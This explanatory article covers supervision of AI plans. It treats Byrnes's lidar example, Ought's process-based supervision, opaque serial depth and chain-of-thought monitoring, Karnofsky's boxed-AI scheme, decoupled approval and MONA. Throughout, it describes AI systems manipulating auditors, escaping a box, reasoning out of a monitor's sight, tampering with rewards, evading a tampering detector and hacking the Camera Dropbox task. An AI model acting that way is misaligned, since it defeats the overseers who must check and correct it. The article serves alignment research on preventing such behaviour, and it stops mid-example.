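# Supervising an AI's plans when its abilities come from pretraining, reinforcement learning or a scaffold

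## What supervising a plan means, and three ways an AI gets its abilities

Plan supervision is an approach to AI safety in which an overseer judges what an AI proposes to do before anyone carries it out. The overseer can be a person, another AI model or both. Supporters hope to stop bad actions before they happen, and in many versions they also train the AI on the overseer's judgements. They disagree about why the approach should work, and much of that disagreement depends on how the AI became able to plan.

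The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gives an example in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”* (2023). Someone asks an AI to work out how to make cheaper automobile lidar, the laser sensor many self-driving cars use to measure distances. The AI thinks for a while and prints a first step, which is to list the different technical approaches to lidar and the parts each one needs. It thinks again and prints step 1.1, which is to search every paper and patent on automobile lidar and group them by technical approach, then thinks more and prints step 1.1.1, and so on. Every so often the overseer picks a printed step at random and judges how good it is compared with other steps the AI could have printed, and that judgement becomes a training signal. The overseer never audits most steps, and a person or a simple script just carries them out, for instance by sending an email the AI has drafted.

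In a two-sentence comment under the post, a reader listed three "sources of smarts" an AI might have: reinforcement learning (RL), unsupervised learning plus finetuning, and unsupervised learning inside an agent that uses no RL. The reader suggested, without giving an argument, that similar-looking schemes such as supervising an AI's proposed plans "might unfold via very different mechanisms" in the three cases. Byrnes had already based his verdict on the first case, since he assumes that future AI will learn by a form of RL. He warns that his criticism may not apply for readers who expect something more like AutoGPT, a 2023 program that calls a language model over and over.

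### The three sources

Pretraining makes a model predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of mostly human text. Write $\pi_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ for the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to token $x_t$ after seeing the tokens before it. Training lowers the loss

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})\Big],$$

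where $D$ is the collection of text. A model that gave the correct token a probability of one half pays about 0.69 for it, and one that gave it one in a hundred pays about 4.6. Finetuning keeps the formula and changes the text, so that the model now learns to imitate examples somebody chose.

This loss doesn't measure whether a plan works. The essay *Where do you get your capabilities from?* argues that people have to do useful things in order to be capable, so a model that reproduces what people write picks up some of their capability. An AI that learned to plan lidar projects this way would presumably propose the sort of steps engineers write down.

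RL puts a score in the place of the text. The model acts, a judge or an environment returns a reward $r_t$ at each step, and training raises the expected sum of discounted rewards

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t\Big].$$

Here $\tau$ is one whole attempt at the task, and the discount $\gamma$, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much later rewards count. At $\gamma = 1$ a reward at the very end counts in full, so training favours early moves that lead to late rewards. At $\gamma = 0.9$ a reward fifty steps away counts for about half a percent of its value. At $\gamma = 0$ only the immediate reward counts for each step, which is called myopic optimisation. RL does not need human examples. MuZero, a DeepMind system, reached expert level at Go, chess and shogi without training on any human games.

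Companies that train language models by RL use a practical variant of this formula. Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes two coding models, explains it. The model makes a group of attempts at the same task, and each attempt $i$ gets a reward $r_i$ when it ends. Subtracting the length-weighted average reward of the other attempts, $b_i$, gives $A_i = r_i - b_i$. If the model makes four attempts of equal length and only one passes the tests, the successful attempt gets $+1$ and each failure gets $-\tfrac{1}{3}$. The loss multiplies the log-probability of every token in an attempt by $A_i$ (and by a factor that corrects for changes in the model's weights since the attempt). If every $A_i$ were 1 and the correction were dropped, the loss would have the form of the imitation loss, computed on the model's own attempts. So RL and finetuning are closer in their mechanics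 than the two formulas above suggest. In RL, though, the model writes its own examples, and the weight on an example can be negative.

The remaining source leaves the weights alone. A scaffold is an ordinary program that calls a frozen model repeatedly and gives it memory, tools and a sequence of tasks:

$$a_t \sim \pi_{\bar\theta}(\,\cdot \mid f(m_t)), \qquad m_{t+1} = g(m_t, a_t, o_t).$$

The function $f$ builds a prompt from the memory $m_t$, the model answers with $a_t$, the program carries out the answer and receives a result $o_t$, and $g$ writes all this back into memory. The bar over $\theta$ means the weights never change. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes this as "Agentic LLM = LLM + Harness", where "harness" is a common word for the scaffold, and describes a loop of reasoning, acting and observing that runs without a person guiding each turn. Anything such an agent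 learns about lidar during the project is stored in $m$, usually as text that people can read. The frozen model's own skill must come from earlier training, which in the commenter's version is pretraining, and the scaffold lets the model apply that skill to a longer task than it could handle in one call.

### Judging the process or the outcome

Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun (2022), of the research nonprofit Ought, drew the distinction that gave Byrnes's post its title. Outcome-based supervision means judging a system by its results and adjusting it to improve them. Process-based supervision means judging whether the steps are the right ones to take, given what people understand about the task. For example, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because its deployment plan and modules were well understood, even though they had no series of earlier telescopes of the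 same kind to go by.

Stuhlmüller and Byun treat outcome-based and process-based supervision as ends of a range, which they illustrate with an AI business adviser. At the outcome end, developers train the adviser on business returns, so it learns to choose what looks good in hindsight. At the process end, it imitates actions that look good in advance to a human supervisor who has AI tools for evaluating them thoroughly. In between, it imitates decisions people made before knowing the results, but when several options look about equally good, an opaque predictor of long-term results picks one. For the lidar project, auditing step 1.1 before the search begins is process-based, while outcome-based supervision would mean waiting to see what the finished sensor costs.

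OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* uses the same terms a little differently. It defines outcome supervision as feedback on a final result, and process supervision as feedback on each step of a chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. This distinction is about how finely the feedback divides the work, while the business adviser example is about whether the judge has already seen what happened. Feedback on a single step can still depend on an observed result. For example, Poolside's training subtracts 0.05 on only the tokens of a step whose tool call produced an error. Anyone who hopes to gain safety by judging plans in advance needs feedback given before the results are known, and step-by-step feedback alone does not guarantee that.

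Whether a scheme is process-based also depends on what counts as a single step. Byrnes objects that each printed step in the lidar example results from thinking nobody has inspected, so calling the scheme process-based "is almost a shell game".

Whether an AI is trained by RL or by imitation doesn't settle whether its supervision is based on outcomes or on process. *Where do you get your capabilities from?* gives a somewhat simplified account of how OpenAI trained ChatGPT from human ratings. The model wrote several texts, people rated them, and training shifted the model towards the texts they rated highly. If the model suggested something harmful, the raters worked out that it would do harm without trying it. This was RL, but its feedback came from judgements made in foresight. The essay notes that other versions of RL connect the AI to the world, or to a simulation of it, and score what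 happens.

### Where the overseer's verdict goes

Discussions of plan supervision often conflate where an AI's ability came from with how the overseer's verdict is used. The verdict can be a training label, which determines whether a step joins the examples a model will imitate; a reward, which is a number the model is trained to increase; or a run-time gate, which determines whether the step goes ahead but doesn't change the model's weights. All three uses are possible wherever the ability came from.

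| Source of ability | Verdict as a training label | Verdict as a reward | Verdict as a gate at run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining with finetuning | Approved steps join the examples the model learns to imitate | The score adjusts a model that already learned to plan from text | The finetuned model proposes, and only approved steps go ahead |
| Reinforcement learning | An RL-trained model proposes, and it or a successor imitates the approved steps | The score itself shapes the planning skill | The skill grew out of other rewards, and the overseer only permits or blocks |
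| Scaffold around a frozen model | The program stores approved steps and shows them to the model as examples | The program's prompts, tools and retry rules change so as to raise the score | The program carries out approved steps and asks again after a refusal |

Suppose the overseer approves of step 1.1, the search through papers and patents. If the AI got its skill from pretraining and finetuning, and the verdict is used as a label, the developers add the step and its context to the finetuning data. Training then makes such a step more likely in similar contexts. The developers leave rejected steps out of the data. *Robo-Harness K1* (2026) describes a robot-controlling agent whose developers did much the same. They started from 107 successful episodes by Google's Gemini, removed invalid or rejected tool calls, and trained a smaller model to imitate the rest. When the data contain only the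 printed steps, the hidden thinking that led to them gets no direct training signal.

When RL uses the verdict as a reward, the overseer gives step 1.1 a score, say 0.8, still before anyone runs the search. If the AI's other attempts at this point averaged 0.5, training raises the probability of everything in the attempt, usually including the thinking, in proportion to the 0.3 difference. Whatever in the thinking raised the score becomes more frequent, whether that was knowledge of lidar or a shrewd guess about the overseer's tastes. Byrnes expects both. He predicts that the explanations attached to steps will grow more elaborate, turn into subtle manipulation, and become outright disinformation where the auditors cannot check them. He still thinks this is much less bad than an AI that manipulates its auditors into helping it escape.

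None of this happens to a frozen model in a scaffold when the verdict is used as a gate. The program holds step 1.1 until the overseer answers. After a yes, it runs the search and saves the results in memory, and after a no, it prompts the model for something else. The model gets no better at pleasing the overseer or at researching lidar. It will keep making the same kinds of mistake at the same rate unless the program has saved something useful in memory.

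The same overseer can produce very different results depending on whether its judgments are used as a gate, a source of labels or a reward. Suppose that one proposed step in ten is bad, and that the overseer passes 90% of the good steps and 20% of the bad ones. If it is used as a gate, about 2.4% of the steps it lets through are bad, and that rate stays the same as long as the model and the tasks do. If the steps it passes are used as training labels, a model that imitates them perfectly also proposes bad steps about 2.4% of the time. Those bad steps are all of the kind that the overseer passes, so a second check by a consistent overseer would catch none of them. If its judgments are used as a reward, the rate is not stable, because training shifts probability towards whatever scores highest. If one bad step scores above every good one, the policy that maximizes the reward proposes that step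 every time. Real training stops well short of that extreme, and how much the three uses differ in practice is an empirical question.

### Agents in use combine the sources

Hardly any capable agent of 2026 belongs in a single row of the table. Poolside pretrained its Laguna models on more than 30 trillion tokens. It then trained them on about 60 billion tokens of chat, reasoning and agent work, finetuned them mainly on examples of agents writing code, and finished with RL. During RL, the models worked inside the same scaffold that Poolside ships to its customers, and the only positive reward came from passing a check at the end of the task, such as a code repository's own tests. When a Laguna model fixes a bug, all three sources have contributed. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes a coding agent trained in a similar order, with more than 290 billion tokens of finetuning before an RL stage that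 spanned several scaffolds. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives less detail about training but also describes pretraining followed by post-training and finetuning.

Abilities can move from one source to another. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) presents a method that revises a coding agent's scaffold while RL trains the model inside it. After training, the researchers removed the written guidance they had given the model, and the gains from it remained, so part of the skill had moved into the weights. The agent still needed the improved tools and the automatic checks around them for full performance.

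The pure cases are therefore tools for thinking. Their use is that one can take a single ability, such as knowing which patents to read first, and ask which source mostly supplies it. An argument about that source then applies to that extent, and how much RL supplies in today's agents is an empirical matter. Five views compete over what, if anything, makes plan supervision safe:

- Stuhlmüller and Byun look to small, readable steps, each with a role that people can understand and little hidden computation behind it.
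- Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk whose version of the scheme is the one Byrnes examines, would never let training reward the AI for what its actions bring about in the world.
- An AI that learned almost everything by imitating people, on another view, will pursue human-typical ends by human-typical means, and a coup against humanity is not among them.
- Some would leave the model's weights unchanged and rely on the program around it, a preference that sits well with Elicit's *Against RL*, where the company, which makes an AI research assistant, calls RL "at best an intermediate step" towards safe superintelligence.
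- Byrnes himself holds that supervising plans will not be enough once RL supplies the planning, because an AI that thinks well enough in private to be useful will probably also form longer-term goals that no audit of its next step can reach.

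## The view that safety comes from small, readable steps

Stuhlmüller and Byun want people to trust an AI system because they understand each thing it does. For Ought, the main technical problem is therefore breaking long tasks into short ones that make sense on their own. People can demonstrate the short tasks or judge attempts at them, and a model can learn each one from either. Dividing up a task is itself a short task, so the system can learn to do that too.

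Their example is a person who wonders whether iron supplements would help or hurt. The system makes the question more specific (what kind of iron, and for what benefit) and searches for papers. It checks whether each paper addresses the question, reports a randomized trial or a meta-analysis of trials, and has an acceptably low risk of bias. It drops the papers that fail a check and summarizes the rest. If none remain, it loosens the question and starts over. A person could check any one of these answers without following the whole review. OpenAI's WebGPT, which answers questions by searching the web, is closer to the outcome end of the range because it learned to use whichever search queries led to highly rated answers.

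Ought expects this approach to work on questions whose results take decades to arrive, such as the long-term effects of a vaccine. The approach also leaves the AI no outcome measure to game. Ought also argues that hidden goals are most dangerous when a model can keep extensive knowledge from people, and that a model with little unreadable computation and memory is less able to do so.

In the business adviser described earlier, the part the supervisor can't see grows from the process end of the range to the outcome end. At the process end, the supervisor can examine the case for every decision. In the middle version, an opaque predictor only chooses between options that seem almost equally good, so no single choice can stray far from what the supervisor would accept, though many in a row still might. At the outcome end, the opaque part makes the whole decision.

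Ought concedes that end-to-end training can almost always do better on any one metric, and that in vision and language it beat more structured systems. Ought hopes that a process-based system would protect itself, because one of its components would reject any change that blurred the others' roles. A commenter on Ought's post asked why the people maintaining such a system would include that safeguard when they face strong pressure to improve the metric.

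### The objection that every step is an outcome

In his "shell game" objection, Byrnes argued that each printed step in the lidar example results from thinking that no one has inspected. The AI might first think up a scheme to escape onto the internet, then write a plea for help to the reader and print it as "Step 1". Developers can plan to supervise the printed steps, but they can only hope that nothing else important happens between them.

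One reply is to keep the AI's unseen processing small. Byrnes is open to this because a language model may not be able to think enough before printing its next token to form a dangerous plan, though he says he doesn't know. With so little unseen processing, he would stop worrying about a treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well until it can get away with something else, but he would also doubt that the AI could "get much useful stuff done". He cannot say where the line falls, though he considers an hour of brainstorming with a giant scratchpad more substantial than one pass through GPT-4, and that more substantial than one pass through GPT-2.

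This view holds only if the unseen thinking in each step can be too little for a dangerous plan but enough for useful work when many steps are combined. Whether this is possible depends on how language models compute.

### Why a long plan would have to pass through text

In *Externalized reasoning oversight* (2022), Tamera Lanham proposed making a language model think out loud and overseeing it by reading the written reasoning. This works only if the written reasoning produces the answer and leaves out nothing important. One of her suggestions for making a model depend on its writing is to give it fewer layers.

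A standard language model, or transformer, produces each token in one forward pass through a fixed stack of layers. A layer can use what lower layers computed at earlier positions in the text. A result from the top of the stack can return to the bottom only as a chosen token, which becomes part of the input to the next pass. Any calculation that needs more sequential steps than the stack allows must therefore go through the text, although a single pass can still do an enormous amount in parallel.

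Fabien Roger (2023), in *The Translucent Thoughts Hypotheses and Their Implications*, built a safety case on this limit. A model with $L$ layers gets about $L$ serial steps from one pass and up to $L \times n$ from writing $n$ tokens. Even if only one token in ten is useful, writing 4,000 tokens gives it 400 times as many serial steps as one pass. Roger expected that the first AIs able to automate all cognitive work would have fewer than 2,000 layers, and that a workable plan to defeat humanity would take more serial steps than that. For comparison, he noted that a human neuron takes about a millisecond to fire, so a person who needs minutes to find a complex deceptive plan uses more than 100,000 serial steps. He gave his whole set of hypotheses only about a 20% chance of being true, assuming such AI arrives before 2030.

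In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) replaced the count of layers with an exact definition. They treat the AI's whole computation as a circuit of simple operations and mark the points where its contents are readable, such as output tokens. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path between readable points in the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same thing. Finding that circuit is generally intractable, so they calculate upper bounds. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the bound is 4,490 for the 1-billion-parameter version and 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter version, an increase of only about 2.6 times for 27 times the parameters.

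Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, written at the nonprofit Redwood Research, count operations a little differently. For a standard transformer with $L$ layers, internal vectors of $D$ numbers and a text of $T$ tokens, they get roughly

$$d_{\text{pass}} \approx L\,\big(4\lceil \log_2 D\rceil + \lceil \log_2 T\rceil + 17\big).$$

With 60 layers, $D = 8{,}192$ and $T = 131{,}072$, this comes to $60 \times (52 + 17 + 17) = 5{,}160$. Doubling the text length adds 60, and doubling the number of layers adds 5,160.

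Some theory suggests that planning in particular needs depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that, under widely believed conjectures, low-depth circuits cannot solve the general problem of planning in a Markov decision process, a standard model of choosing actions over time. That result concerns how difficulty grows with problem size, so it gives no threshold for a particular model and plot.

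The argument is strongest for a pretrained model. Such a model learned to reason from human text, so it already has the mechanisms to continue a line of thought in words, and it mostly uses words as people do. Roger argues that a private code would require new mechanisms that later training would struggle to build. The talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* adds that models often fail to keep a piece of information out of their reasoning, even when told to.

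A model could also cause harm without planning at the time, if training has stored a harmful strategy in its weights. Roger thinks this is unlikely for a takeover, because nothing in training rewards the first 1% of a takeover plan. But he allows that an AI far better than people at hacking might succeed with crude heuristics.

### What models can solve without writing

In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) gave models 907 mostly easy competition maths problems and made them answer immediately with just a number. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 got 45% right this way, and 90.6% when it had 12,000 tokens for reasoning.

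To express in human terms how much a model can work out without writing down its steps, Greenblatt had Opus 4.5 estimate how long each problem would take a typical qualifier for the AIME, a hard American high school maths contest. When he repeated the problem five times in the prompt, the model solved about half of those rated at three to four minutes. One asked how many ways the police could handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs, and Opus 4.5 got it right. The times are a model's guesses, and skill at maths may not predict skill at scheming. But a few minutes of a strong student's thinking is more than the phrase "a single forward pass" might suggest. It seems like enough for a simple lie, but far too little for the sort of plan Roger has in mind.

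Greenblatt also found that meaningless text in the prompt can improve a model's answers. When the prompt counted from 1 to 300 between the problem and the answer, Opus 4.5's score rose from 45% to 51%, and 300 words of lorem ipsum did just as well. Because the filler was part of the prompt, it let the model compute at more positions in parallel but gave it no extra serial steps. Claude 3 Opus was the first model to benefit measurably, so the ability existed long before Greenblatt reported it. Even when an overseer can easily read a passage, the computation that accompanies it may have nothing to do with its words.

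Models are also getting better at solving problems without writing out the steps. On generated arithmetic expressions with five to seven operations, and with no filler, GPT-3.5 scored 6.7%, GPT-4o 15.0%, GPT-5.2 25.0% and Google's Gemini 3 Pro 53.2%. Sheffield and colleagues found that the depth of open-weight models has grown only slowly in recent years. If closed models are similar, training is enabling models to do more in each pass with little added depth, and a limit on depth would not prevent this improvement.

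*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) tested planning more directly. Its puzzle has a central node with several chains of equal length leading out of it. The model sees all the connections and the name of one chain's last node, and must name the first node on that chain. No local clue reveals the answer, so the model has to trace the chain internally. The researchers trained each model on a single chain length and gave feedback only on the final answer.

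A tiny transformer learned to handle chains of up to three steps, and finetuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B handled up to five. GPT-5.4, which the researchers could prompt with examples but not finetune, reached seven. A model counted as handling a given length if it scored reliably above chance. When the researchers let models write out the trace, the models solved twenty-step puzzles after only 20 training updates.

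These ceilings are less reassuring than they look, because they apply to what training discovers from hard examples alone, and ordinary training also includes plenty of easy ones. The architecture can handle longer chains. Models that had learned on five-step chains could then solve some chains of eight steps, and Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which small transformers handled at least fifteen steps in one pass after training on a mixture of short and long chains.

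Two other studies from early 2026 found weak unwritten reasoning on harder material. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* tested models by cutting off their written reasoning early. With none of it left, models still solved around 20% of simple maths problems in languages such as French and Chinese, but the study detected hardly any unwritten reasoning on AIME-level problems. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* looked inside models that had just begun to reason and found a rough gist of the final answer, usually less accurate than the answer the same model gave when it had to reply immediately.

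This evidence partly answers Byrnes's rejoinder. Opus 4.5 doubled its score by writing out its reasoning, and the graph models went from fewer than ten steps to twenty, so a system can do much more than any one of its small, unseen steps would allow. But the overseer has to read the reasoning, which at 12,000 tokens for one easy contest problem could run to about 9,000 words. An overseer who skips it can judge only the outcome.

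### When the thinking between steps is long

So far every token has counted as a readable step. In Karnofsky's version of plan supervision, which does not depend on small steps, Byrnes says an AI could brainstorm for five hours with nobody watching and then propose an email. If the overseer reads none of the $n$ tokens written in that time, the longest unseen path is about

$$d_{\text{unseen}} \approx n \cdot d_{\text{pass}}.$$

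For the 60-layer model above, 12,000 unread tokens raise it from 5,160 to about 62 million. The architecture is the same in both cases.

RL makes long thinking more of a problem because it rewards useful thinking, whether or not people can follow it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect readable reasoning where training has pushed a model to imitate human text or to look good to people, but they warn that training for successful reasoning adds a competing incentive. In March 2026, they judged that pretraining still shaped the chain of thought more, but that a large increase in reasoning training might change this. Roger wrote that his hypotheses could fail for the same reason, because with enough RL a model might develop a language more powerful than English for its own use. It could also hide information in ordinary-looking sentences.

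Ought wants readable steps and direct supervision of each one, but these can work against each other. According to an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, process supervision may require training the chain of thought, which could make that chain less useful for monitoring. If the supervision is used as a reward, and not just to approve or block steps at run time, the model may learn to write reasoning that looks good to the supervisor.

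### Reasoning in hidden activations

Some designs let a model continue a line of thought without writing anything. In COCONUT, a method from Meta, the model feeds its final internal state straight back in as the next input and skips the choice of a word. Redwood Research works out how this and other designs change the longest unseen path:

| Design | What carries the reasoning forward | Longest unseen path |
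|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | Written tokens | One forward pass |
| Looped transformer, whole stack repeated $k$ times per token | Internal state, until the next token | About $k$ passes |
| COCONUT-style reasoning for $n$ steps | Internal state, from step to step | About $n$ passes |
| Opaque memory | Stored internal states | Grows with the longest chain of memories |

A thousand COCONUT steps would multiply the depth by a thousand, and an overseer would have no text to read until the steps ended. The argument that long plans must appear in writing would not apply to a model that worked this way.

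Looping is the milder case, and it may already be in wide use. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026), OpenAI has begun using recurrent depth, another name for looping. *What Is a Looped Transformer?*, a software vendor's guide, quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, saying the computational depth of the company's frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* adds that looping does not build up an unbounded hidden state over a whole answer. The machine learning writer Sebastian Raschka argues that a larger model would have the same effect, because it can also compute more before each token and write less.

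Redwood Research estimates that doubling depth by looping, though a small change next to a factor of a thousand, equals years of growth within the ordinary design, and the next increase would need only a higher loop count. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Redwood Research considers the cause unclear, but consistent with greater depth. Pachocki told critics that he expected monitoring to get harder for reasons unrelated to architecture.

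Developers can calculate a model's depth before training it, and Redwood Research wants them to publish the figure. Redwood found no depth above 17,000 among open-weight models that reason in writing, and would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. Its measure deliberately counts written tokens as readable even if RL has garbled them. A low depth can therefore show that a model has little room to reason outside its text, but someone still has to check whether the text makes sense.

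## The view that safety comes from never rewarding real-world results

An overseer who cannot follow an AI's thinking can still control what the AI's training rewards. In Karnofsky's version of plan supervision, the AI may think for hours in ways nobody can read, but no training signal depends on how its actions turned out. He hopes this rule alone would remove a large part of the danger.

The idea comes from approval-directed agents, which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed in 2014. In his example, an AI called Arthur estimates how highly a person called Hugh would rate each available action if Hugh considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. An action's consequences affect Arthur's choice only through Hugh's opinion of them. In chess, for example, Arthur plays the move Hugh would think best, even if another move would win.

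Christiano accepted that the weaker of Arthur and Hugh limits how good the decisions can be, but he expected milder failures. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions carelessly, Arthur becomes a half-hearted assistant. By contrast, an agent with a slightly wrong goal could end up working against its users, and would have a reason to hide it.

### Why long, unreadable thinking is allowed

In Byrnes's reconstruction of Karnofsky's scheme, the AI thinks inside a box, where it can't send anything to the internet or talk to people, though it may read a saved copy of the web. Anything it wants done outside has to go into a printed step, as in the lidar example. Occasionally a step is audited, always before anyone carries it out. These audits are the only source of training signal, and each update applies only to what the AI did since completing its previous step, treating everything earlier as fixed.

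To see why the last condition matters, suppose that step 3 of the lidar project is an email to a supplier containing a lie that nobody audits. The lie lets step 7 propose buying lasers at an unusually low price, and the overseer likes step 7 very much. If step 3 received credit for step 7, training would make dishonest emails more likely, even though no overseer approved of one. Under Karnofsky's rule, only the thinking that produced step 7 receives that credit. Training can favour the email only if an overseer reads it before it is sent and likes it.

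Karnofsky describes a gradual danger. An AI acquires a little money or influence in a way it shouldn't, nobody notices, and it does better at its task as a result. Training then reinforces what it did, and over many rounds the AI becomes bolder and better at hiding what it does. Karnofsky's *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* explains why a list of forbidden actions might not prevent this. He would recognize an obviously dangerous action, but he can't say cleanly what separates it from a harmless one, since a poisonous chemical, for example, may also have good uses. An AI's habit of avoiding such actions might therefore not carry over to new situations. The discussion considers the case of people pushing AIs to do creative things that humans couldn't do, "using largely outcomes-based training".

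Long private thinking fits this scheme because the AI can't acquire money or influence while it is in the box. Training may reinforce a strange and effective way of brainstorming, but it can't reinforce a successful bribe, because no bribe happened during the period the update covers. Byrnes finds it far-fetched that an AI would get slightly out of the box by accident, score better because of it, and so learn to do it again, and he thinks ordinary computer security could prevent this. He agrees that the scheme solves the gradual problem, but he expects it to limit the AI's abilities too much and to leave an AI's hidden long-term goals untouched.

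### Scoring an action the agent did not take

Auditing a proposal before anyone acts on it also protects the score, because an action already taken may have changed the overseer or the system that records the judgement. But waiting for an overseer is slow. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) presents a way to get similar protection without the wait.

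At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out the first, $a$, and asks the overseer to score the second, $k$. Training uses only the score for $k$. If $a$ tampers with the scoring, it affects the score of an unrelated action, so training gives $a$ no credit for the tampering.

The mathematics is short. Let $\delta(s,k)$ be the overseer's honest score for $k$ in situation $s$, and suppose that tampering adds some amount $c$ to whatever score comes in. The expected update is then

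$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k)+c)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big].$$

The last term splits into two factors because $a$ and $k$ are independent. The second factor is zero because the probabilities of all actions always sum to one, so the tampering drops out on average. This argument depends on the assumption that tampering adds the same amount to every score. An agent that persuaded its overseer to favor one particular kind of action would violate this assumption, and Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that many realistic forms of tampering violate it too.

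The experiment tested the method in a 3D game in which an agent collects apples. The game stores the agent's score as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push. The approval came from a network trained earlier on the true rewards, so the overseer was unusually well informed. The network was not designed to penalize tampering.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
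|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary RL with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Myopic approval (Q-learning) | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval (Q-learning) | 12% | 11.9 |
| Myopic approval (policy gradient) | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval (policy gradient) | 6% | 13.7 |
| RL trained on true rewards it could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Myopic approval alone prevented most of the tampering. Agents trained this way never went out of their way to reach the blocks, but when the blocks lay on the route to the apples, they threw them to raise their score and then went back to collecting. Myopia removed the incentive to create opportunities for tampering, but not the incentive to use one at hand. Decoupling then mostly removed that second incentive. The detector did worse than either myopia or decoupling. It had caught nearly all tampering by an agent that had never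 trained against it, but an agent that did train against it learned to evade it.

The table can't show how much of the improvement came from myopia. The ordinary agent learned from rewards and the others learned from approval, so the agents differed in feedback as well as horizon.

### The formal version

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, separated the two. Rohin Shah confirmed that this is the same idea Byrnes described, in the comments under a blog post by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, also titled *MONA*. Shah believed he had got the idea from Christiano, directly or through Christiano's writing.

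The method targets multi-step reward hacking. Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designer would not want. In the single-step kind, one undesired action earns the high reward, as when a chatbot flatters a user. In the multi-step kind, an undesired strategy earns a high total reward over several steps, at least two of which are needed together, as in the lidar email example. Farquhar and colleagues consider the multi-step kind more dangerous because early steps can undermine the evaluation of later ones, or lead to situations so unfamiliar that nobody can judge them.

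Written for a single action in state $s_i$, ordinary RL's objective is:

$$\pi(s_i) = \operatorname*{argmax}_{\pi}\Big( r(s_i,\pi(s_i)) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j,\pi(s_j))\Big]\Big).$$

Myopic optimization ($\gamma = 0$) keeps only the immediate reward, $r(s_i,\pi(s_i))$. An agent trained on this alone would be useless for most projects, since listing the approaches to lidar earns nothing by itself. MONA therefore adds a second term:

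$$\pi(s_i) = \operatorname*{argmax}_{\pi}\big( r^I(s_i,\pi(s_i)) + r^A(s_i,\pi(s_i))\big).$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the non-myopic approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing what follows. The agent can still learn to act for the long term, but only in ways the overseer understood well enough to reward. The change to the training code is small. Developers cut each recorded episode into single steps, add the approval to each step's reward, and run the usual update.

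Theorem 3.1 of the paper expresses the safety claim in terms of control incentives. Draw a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. Training gives an agent a control incentive over some variable if a path of arrows leads from the agent's action, through that variable, to a quantity that training increases. For ordinary RL such paths run from action $a_i$ through every later state to every later reward:

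$$a_i \to s_i \to s_{i+1} \to \cdots \to s_j \to r_j.$$

The agent therefore has control incentives over $s_i,\dots,s_T$ and $r_i,\dots,r_T$, where $s_i$ in this diagram is the state that the action directly affects. Under MONA, training adjusts $a_i$ without counting rewards after step $i$, so the agent has control incentives only over $s_i$, $r^I_i$ and $r^A_i$.

The proof takes only a few lines once the diagram is given, so the argument depends mostly on whether the diagram is right. The diagram has no arrow from later events to the approval, and an overseer who waits to see what happens before approving would add one. The theorem also doesn't remove the incentive to influence $r^A_i$ itself, for instance by making a bad step sound promising. And it describes only what training rewards, so the trained network could still have learned a different goal.

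Another theorem covers the case where the approval equals the value of handing the task to an expert after the current step. An agent that perfectly maximizes the MONA objective then does at least as well as the expert from every state, because at each step it picks the action that would leave the expert best placed. If the expert is optimal, so is the agent. An agent trained this way could therefore surpass the expert, which a perfect imitator could not.

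### A camera, two boxes and a hole

The simplest of the three experiments is Camera Dropbox, a puzzle on a 4×4 grid. The agent is meant to push one of two boxes into a hole in a corner. A camera watches the hole, and the episode ends when it detects a box going in. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each box in the hole and loses 0.01 at every step, and an episode lasts at most 50 steps. The agent can collect the reward twice by first blocking the camera's view with one box, then getting both boxes into the hole.

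Ordinary RL favours this trick because an honest episode always earns a reward of less than 1, while even the slowest successful cheat earns 1.50 after losing 0.50 to the step penalty.

Whether this matters depends on how many steps of future reward the agent is trained to count. Suppose that from some starting position the honest route takes 5 steps, while an agent that cheats drops its first box at step 10 and its second at step 15. Over 5 steps, the honest route earns 0.95 and cheating earns only penalties. Over 10 steps, the honest route is still better, at 0.95 to 0.90. Over 15 steps, cheating earns 1.85, nearly twice as much as the honest route.

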